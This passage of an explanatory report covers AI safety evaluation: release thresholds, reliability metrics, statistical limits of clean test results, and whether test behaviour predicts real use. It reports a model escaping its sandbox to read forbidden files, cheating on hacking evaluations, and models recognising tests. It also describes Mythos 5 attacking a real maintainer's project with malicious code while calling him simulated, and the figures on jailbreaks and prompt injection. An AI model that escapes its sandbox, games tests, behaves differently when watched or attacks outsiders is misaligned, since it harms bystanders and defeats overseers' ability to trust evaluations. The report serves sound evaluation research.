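Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. One outside evaluator, METR, tested the model's ability to automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. Another outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity.

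The testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates how quickly outside testers have to work. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after testing began.

In that time, SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with its classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1 per cent of requests to help evade DNA screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had blocked these requests all along, so ordinary users would probably have had some protection. But jailbreaks can get past classifiers, and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers. OpenAI also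 adjusted the model's refusals after seeing that it had become less resistant to jailbreaks (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

### Deciding to release

Anthropic could not say confidently whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold for known weapons, so it treated the model as if it does and applied the matching safeguards. It argues that the model falls short of the threshold for new weapons mainly on the basis of the expert panels, which found that the model rarely has new ideas, accepts the user's framing of a problem, sometimes misstates published research, and presents guesses, including some dose figures, as firm estimates.

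Most of these are failures of reliability. They would also make the model answer questions about an airline's refund rules poorly, but Anthropic counted them as reasons why it was safe to release. A more dependable model would therefore be closer to the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic did not rely on this reasoning alone. It also kept the stricter biology safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5.

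For automated AI research, the most important evidence came from Anthropic's staff, who had used the model in their daily work and did not think it was close to replacing senior researchers. The company no longer runs many of its older research tests because recent models have beaten the best human scores on them. It also reported that, by its internal measures, AI had not produced a sustained doubling of progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that the speed-up inside Anthropic was about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times, which would put the company close to or past its threshold.

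In another test, the helpful-only version ran influence campaigns well enough to score in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to distinguish recent models from one another. Both objections are fair, but a developer that sets the threshold and also decides whether a score counts has a lot of freedom to reach the conclusion it wants.

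Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cyberattacks, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself. Before the release, OpenAI said it would at first give only a group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. It then released the model with stronger protections. OpenAI now requires its models to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they act as intended, before its own staff can use them.

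### What a reader can check

Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, less often, a risk report covering all its models. Readers of the system card can see how the company words its thresholds and, for some tests, the time limits and number of attempts. They can also compare the test scores with the cutoffs and judge whether the stated reasons support the release decision.

It is much harder to check whether the scores are right. The RNA and virus-shell data are unpublished because a model could otherwise have seen the answers in training. Readers can see the experts' ratings but cannot repeat their sessions, because the helpful-only version is not on sale. Anthropic summarises what went wrong when its staff used the model but quotes no examples, and it has removed many of its measures of research speed from the public risk report. Outsiders are therefore least able to check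 the evidence that counted most in the decision on automated research.

System cards can also contain mistakes. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had set up the test incorrectly. OpenAI had already added a warning that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in some settings.

### Measuring consistency

The airline can't tell from a model's average score whether its chatbot will get the same task right every time. If the chatbot succeeds at a task with probability *p* and each run is independent, the probability that all *k* runs succeed is *p*^*k*. With a success rate of 90 per cent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. To get eight in a row nine times out of ten, the chatbot would need a success rate of almost 99 per cent on each run.

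A chatbot that averages 90 per cent over many tasks may be more or less consistent from run to run. If it has a 90 per cent chance on every task, it will get all eight runs right on about 43 per cent of tasks, which is the lowest possible share when runs are independent. If it always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth, the share is 90 per cent. Testers have to repeat each task to find out how consistent a real system is.

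Pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, while the similarly named pass@*k* is the chance that at least one does. For a model with a 50 per cent success rate and eight attempts, pass^*k* is 0.4 per cent and pass@*k* is 99.6 per cent. Pass@*k* may matter to a programmer who can try eight versions of a fix and keep the one that works, but it is less relevant to an airline passenger who gets only one answer.

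Developers already apply the stricter standard to attacks. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a model passes only if it resists all *n* attempts. The same standard can be applied to OpenAI's results for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in what the model reads. In one such test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of automated attacks, up from 96.23 per cent. If attacks were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would have risen from about 2 per cent to 81 per cent, which would still give an attacker who made 100 attempts about a one-in-five chance of succeeding at least once.

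Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures to cover more of what makes a system dependable:

- Four measures of consistency record whether an agent gets the same result each time, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.
- Three measures of robustness compare its normal accuracy with its accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions.
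- Three measures of predictability compare its stated confidence with its results. They test whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and how well it does on both together.
- Two measures of safety record how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

Each task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and the overall score is the average across tasks. If a task is run five times, five successes give a score of 1 and four give 0.36. Five failures also give 1, because the formula measures consistency, not correctness.

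Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy on these measures. No model was very consistent in its results. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Most still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the request was reworded. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. The researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, so users who leave it on may see more variation. They also dropped 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because those tasks contained errors, such as wrong answers in the marking key.

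The overall score may even overstate the newer models' reliability. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety so that averaging does not hide rare but serious failures. It measures predictability with the Brier score, which partly depends on accuracy. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent confidence scores 0.79. One that is right 95 per cent of the time and always states 95 per cent confidence scores 0.95, although both models state the same confidence for their wrong answers as for their right ones. Some of the small rise in reliability could therefore come from higher accuracy.

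### Catastrophic risks and everyday reliability

Page counts by subject are a rough guide to a system card's priorities. Excluding the introduction and appendix, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 divides as follows.

| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, including honesty and evading oversight | 49 | 26% |
| Catastrophic-risk thresholds and cyberattacks | 45 | 23% |
| Capabilities, such as coding, science and office work | 40 | 21% |
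| Welfare of the model itself | 27 | 14% |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 18 | 9% |
| Misuse of agents and prompt injection | 13 | 7% |

The card has no separate chapter on everyday reliability. Its capabilities chapter covers correctness at length, and about nine pages on prompt injection are relevant to security. But factual errors get about one page, and no heading concerns whether the model performs equally well when given the same task twice. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is similar, with about one page on factual errors and two on health, compared with roughly fifty on alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

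Some alignment tests measure things that ordinary users care about, so the division is less sharp than the page counts suggest. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. It also found that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low.

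Like the system cards, the laws put extreme risks first, and they don't make developers test for everyday reliability. The company that builds the product may be better placed to do some of that everyday testing. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into full use, with higher minimums for agents that work without supervision. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant to an airline employee who checks each refund, but the airline shouldn't let it pay refunds by itself. The model's developer can't set these minimums in advance because it doesn't know whether anyone will check the agent's work.

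## How much does a clean test result prove?

If an airline tests its chatbot on 300 refund requests and finds no mistakes, it can be fairly confident that the chatbot gets fewer than 1 in 100 such requests wrong. But the airline has learned almost nothing about a mistake that happens once in 100,000 requests, and a model with hundreds of millions of users will make mistakes that rare every day.

### The 3/n rule

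If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 299 clean trials is just under 5 per cent, and at higher rates it is lower still. So 299 clean trials rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The same reasoning gives a limit for any number of trials. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest failure rate that a clean result cannot rule out is about 3/*n*. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use it, under regulatory guidance, for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.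 The rule works only if the researchers would have noticed the side effect had it occurred, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 or higher with 95% confidence takes 299,572 trials without a failure. Even then, if people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 1,000 failures a day.

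### How far a clean result should change a regulator's mind

A regulator can't work out from a 95 per cent limit alone how likely the model is to be dangerous, because that also depends on what the regulator had reason to believe before the test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much the test adds. Kaur compares a dangerous model, which produces harmful output at rate *p*, with an acceptable one, which does so at a lower rate *rp*. In the main examples *r* is 0.5, because halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim.

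The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the dangerous model would produce it, divided by the chance that the acceptable model would:

Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

The new odds of danger are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of such requests and an acceptable model to 0.5 per cent, the dangerous model is about 0.07 times as likely as the acceptable one to give 520 clean answers. A regulator who began with a 50 per cent chance of danger should lower it to about 7 per cent. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, and the same result lowers the chance only to 44 per cent.

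The formula also gives the number of clean trials needed to multiply the odds by some target τ:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

The target is τ = 1/(*L* × *O*), where releasing a dangerous model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay and *O* is the odds of danger before the test. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad needs the odds to fall 100-fold. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent.

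| Harm rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 prompts | Clean trials needed to rule the rate out at 95% | Clean trials needed to cut the odds of danger tenfold | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 1,000 |

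If testers can run at most *N* trials, even a perfect score falls short of the target when the harm rate is below about −ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)]. With 100,000 trials and the modest aim of halving the odds, that threshold is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000 trials, and a developer with plenty of computing power could run more. But lowering the threshold tenfold takes ten times as many trials, and the prompts must differ enough to count as separate trials.

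Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is rarer than this, because nobody has measured those rates well. The rate also depends on the grader. A grader that counts borderline answers as harmful will find more failures, which can make failures in a category common enough for testing to detect again.

For rare harms, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. If a dangerous model fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 per cent, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1.54, a bigger change than a clean result makes. At 1 and 0.5 per cent, Kaur finds that the clean result is the stronger evidence. A dangerous model would fail about five times in 520 prompts at those rates, so even a result with one failure favours the acceptable model. But a failure that testers can reproduce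 proves that the model is capable of the harm, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven are big enough for a clean result to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent. None can rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent, since a model with that rate would get a clean result on the largest suite 12 per cent of the time.

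Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than estimating an upper limit for one. If one model's harm rate is 1 per cent and another's is half that, the suites have a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting the difference, depending on the suite. For AdvBench the chance is 23 per cent, so a developer who had halved a model's harm rate would usually fail to show it. Raising the chance to 80 per cent would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

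This audit assesses the suites' size, not their quality. Kaur applied the same assumed harm rates to every suite, although the suites measure different things. One tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

A clean result probably proves less than these figures suggest, because they are calculated as if every prompt were an independent trial. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the rest. The standard correction divides the number of prompts, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide as much evidence as roughly 150 independent ones.

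Developers' reports often leave out the information readers need to make this correction. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. As Kaur points out, readers can't work out the failure rate per response, the rate that matters to users.

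### Why a few good trials can outweigh thousands

How much a clean result proves depends on how much less likely a dangerous model is to pass the test than an acceptable one. In an example with invented rates, Kaur supposes that a team of expert attackers can get harmful output from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team attacks a model and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold (0.1/0.9). If dangerous models instead gave harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts 0.1 per cent of the time, and acceptable models 0.05 per cent of the time, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much.

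A less discriminating team might succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. Five failed attacks by this team would be weaker evidence of safety than one by the more discriminating team. If a team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failures would be no evidence of safety. Both teams could advertise the same 90 per cent success rate against dangerous models, so a high attack success rate is not enough to show that a test is good.

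A developer can measure how often testers catch a dangerous model by giving them one it knows has the dangerous ability. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the testers' success rate. Measuring how often testers succeed against an acceptable model is harder, because someone must first establish that the model is acceptable. Without both figures, it is hard to weigh a statement such as Anthropic's that it had no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

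Testers can also overstate their evidence by counting prompts instead of independent trials. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or a fresh approach. A regulator who judged compliance with a red-teaming duty by the number of prompts would therefore reward testers for adding prompts to the same trial, which takes less effort than starting a new one.

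### The older problem of critical software

Engineers ran into these limits in aircraft software decades ago. Civil aviation's best-known target is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this target is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

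They estimated that software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours, if the observer has no other information. That gives it an even chance of lasting as long again. To show that software has an even chance of lasting another billion hours, engineers would have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

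An observer with good reasons to trust the software can start with more confidence, but then most of the final confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the software must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and engineers can test it for only 1,000. If an observer starts out believing there is a 46 per cent chance that the software will last that long, a clean test raises that to 50 per cent.

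In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Predicting reliability from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs doesn't solve the problem. For one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the trend implied that programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Fixes can also introduce new bugs.

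Another idea was to have separate teams write the same program and use whichever output most versions agreed on. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are hard for everyone. Aviation's standards bodies accepted that nobody could demonstrate such low failure rates, and their software standard asked for good practice and documentation instead.

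Developers can test general-purpose AI faster than flight software because they can run thousands of copies at once and needn't wait for real events. Butler and Finelli allow for this. If a system receives one input a month in use but each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers could reach the aviation target in 16 days. Running 300,000 short chatbot conversations is therefore feasible, though 300,000 day-long tasks for an agent would be very expensive. Testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

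### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

A pass or fail leaves out useful information. A model may answer two prompts safely even though its chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 50 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those chances to predict the worst prompt that a model will meet in wider use:

1. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability *p* of the harmful behaviour.
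2. They convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and fit a straight line.
4. They extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. In tests on Anthropic models from 2024, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. In a wider set of forecasts of the worst prompt, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent of all the forecasts were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority must have missed by much more.

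The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. It also assumes that the line stays straight, which Jones and colleagues checked over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would cover a millionfold increase.

Most of their experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but a model can express the same instructions in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of any harmful answer to a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample its answers, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular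 harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Using this technique, called importance sampling, they estimated harm rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Testing each prompt only once can be badly misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74 per cent had produced at least one. For another model, rephrasing one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk from another.

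Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which outside testers often lack, and a grader that recognises harmful answers. The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's kinds of failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling only from the original model and devoting more computation to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. These methods greatly reduce the computation needed to measure rare failures, but Angell and colleagues tested theirs only on single replies from small models that don't reason at length, and agents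 doing long tasks are a harder case.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

A developer can also combine tests with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. The model report under the EU's code of practice has a similar purpose.

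Littlewood and Strigini expected combining evidence to help, but only modestly. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and nothing else is known, they put the chance that it will succeed again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is about 92 per cent, which provides some support, but far too little for a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

Longer arguments also require more confidence in each part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-part fragment of an argument that a model would not add to the risk of cyberattacks. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, a reader would need to be 99.3 per cent confident in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), assuming that the parts are independent and the conclusion depends on all of them.

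Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might be more reliable than one. If two arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. But arguments can fail together, as separately written programs do. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, a clean benchmark result and a failed attack by experts could both mislead for the same reason. Kaur argues that more tests would then do little good, because the model's strategy limits what any of them can reveal.

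Feakins and colleagues object that current safety cases for AI mostly argue that a developer looked for problems around the time of release and found none. Aircraft engineers judge a plane's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by its test results. For an AI model, comparable evidence might include how the developer chose training methods to limit dangerous abilities. This is a good reason to require records from the start of development, though such records may be weaker evidence for AI than for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers can build a physical part stronger than it needs to be, but even ordinary software lacks that kind of safety margin.

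Britain's nuclear guidelines dealt with this by not letting plant designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. A plant that needed a lower risk had to have separate protection. An airline could likewise assume that its chatbot will sometimes approve a false claim, and use a separate, simpler program to block any refund above a fixed amount until an employee has checked it.

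## Does behaviour under test predict behaviour in use?

A test result is a good guide to everyday use only if the test resembles that use. An airline's chatbot can pass 3,000 test requests and still let passengers down, for any of four reasons:

- the test measures something other than what its label says;
- the model saw the test questions during training;
- passengers ask for different things, or write in different languages, from the testers;
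- the model recognises the test and behaves differently in it.

Running more trials solves none of these problems, because every extra trial has the same flaw.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring them. Its construct validity is how well the score reflects what the benchmark is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can measure directly, and the same problem applies to a model's "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Suppose an airline tests a chatbot's "refund accuracy" with multiple-choice questions about its refund policy. A high score shows that the chatbot knows the policy, but the airline needs to know whether it can apply the policy to a rambling message that leaves out the booking date.

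In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults in language model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed those papers.

| Fault | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No complete real-world tasks | Over 90% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing results | 84% |
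| A disputed or unclear definition of the thing measured (among those that gave a definition) | 48% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 47% |
| Questions chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain | At least 27% |
| No definition of the thing measured | 22% |

Benchmarks built from questions that are easy to obtain can be misleading. Some reuse problems from a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the organisers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on those problems doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks also require answers in a particular format, so a model can lose marks for formatting even when its answer is correct.

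The reviewers had to make judgement calls, and when two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers stop at 2024 and come from academic conferences, so the percentages may not apply to the tests that developers now write for their safety frameworks. But those tests can have the same kind of fault. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *Updates on AISI's work* in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking skills. If a grader counts a cheated solution as a success, the score partly measures the model's skill at exploiting the test.

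One way to check a benchmark is to compare it with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on benchmarks for the same ability should rise and fall together. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should be more closely related to each other than to scores on a test of a different ability. But two unrealistic tests can agree perfectly, so this check can't replace a comparison with real use.

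### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which can include published benchmarks and their answers, a problem known as contamination. A model that can solve 60 per cent of unseen problems but has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of the test will score 72 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6). Bean and colleagues found that roughly four in ten benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely. Safety tests have a similar weakness, because a developer can train a model to refuse a well-known list of harmful requests without making it refuse similar requests that aren't on the list.

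The usual remedy is to withhold the questions, as Anthropic does with its RNA data. Testers can also write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. In the example above, the model would score 72 per cent on the old questions and 60 per cent on the new ones, and the 12-point gap would be due to memorised answers. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison whenever researchers adapt an old benchmark.

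If test questions are kept secret, outsiders can't check whether they are any good, and a tester who runs them on a developer's servers has still shown them to the developer. Secrecy also deals only with memorised answers, so the airline could use a secret set of multiple-choice questions and still learn little about how a model handles rambling messages.

### Different users and different tasks

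An average test score depends on the mix of requests in the test. Suppose an airline's chatbot gets 95 per cent of English requests right and 80 per cent of Portuguese ones. If nine-tenths of the test requests are in English and the rest are in Portuguese, it scores 93.5 per cent. If passengers' requests are split evenly between the two languages, the same chatbot gets only 87.5 per cent of them right.

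*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from more specialised systems. Speech recognition makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and programs that detect skin cancer are more accurate on lighter skin. In both cases researchers knew what the system was for and could choose which groups to compare. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this for every product built on it, so Raman and colleagues want the companies that deploy a model to do much of this testing.

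A developer with many existing users can at least test a new model on the kinds of request that those users make. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026:

1. They took past conversations with earlier models, with measures to protect users' privacy.
2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. They counted how often it misbehaved, for instance by lying about its use of a tool.
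4. After release, they made the same count in real conversations and compared the two.

OpenAI's study covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before looking at real usage, so nobody could adjust them afterwards.

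*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose frequency in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time. Forecasts from deliberately challenging prompts, which are closer to how developers usually test safety, were right 54 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss. Such prompts may still be useful for finding out whether a model can misbehave at all.

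The evidence on the size of the changes is weaker. Among behaviours with large changes, the simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 cases. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least that well by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The study comes from the company that developed the method, and only a company with a large stock of real conversations can repeat it. Because the simulation relies on old conversations, it can't cover uses that people invent after release.

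The method is hardest to apply to agents, whose behaviour depends on files, connected accounts and network services that the tester has to imitate. Test results that did not carry over to use have also recently caused the most trouble with agents.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can fail to predict how a product behaves in use if the product behaves differently when tested. Some diesel cars did so because engineers had deliberately written software that reduced emissions during official tests. A language model can detect signs that it is being tested even if nobody designed it to.

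Signs that a situation is a test can bias the result in either direction. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it concludes that the situation is simulated and no one will be harmed, or better if it suspects that its own conduct is being tested.

AISI had to separate the two effects after Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test in July. The model described the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, as a simulated character. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI investigated how far this failure of alignment contributed to the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

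The researchers replayed the incident from just before the model submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added between 0 and 16 clarifications, which indicated or stated outright that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses, so nobody was at risk. Separately, the researchers asked the models whether an attack would harm a real person.

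The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, it answered correctly more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even with all 16, it continued to attack or prepare an attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI frequently continued in situations where they answered that doing so would cause harm. For three of the five, this gap between answers and actions was slight or absent when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

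A regulator who tested these models by asking them what is harmful would have got reassuring answers. Such a test measures a model's judgement, but it might easily be labelled a "safety" test.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Share with an attempted delivery |
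|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look far safer, but their output also mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation. If all 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were independent, the clean result would rule out a rate of misbehaviour above about 1 per cent, but only in situations that the model is equally likely to identify as a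 test.

GPT-6 Astra's result, by contrast, may overstate how often the model would attack a target it believed was real. In 89 per cent of its runs, its written reasoning stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. AISI still advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because models sometimes also think real situations are fake. An agent that makes this mistake can do damage. In 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation.

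These percentages don't predict how often a model will attack someone in ordinary use. The scenarios all involved hacking, and each began with a summary of failed attempts, which may make models more likely to take an illegitimate route. In the original tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The researchers also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

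OpenAI's replayed conversations partly address this problem. In them, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. But this result is reassuring mostly about chat, while the AISI findings concern agents on long tasks.

### The thing tested is often not the thing used

Even a realistic test of a model may not predict how the product behaves, because the airline adds its own instructions, connects the chatbot to its booking system and perhaps installs a filter. Instructions to "keep the customer happy" might make the chatbot approve more false claims, and with access to bookings it could issue a wrong refund as well as give a wrong answer. The filter may make the product safer than the model. AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity filters for its experiments, so the rates it measured don't apply to a product with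 those filters on.

Additions can also make a model more capable than its test suggested. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the main ones into three kinds:

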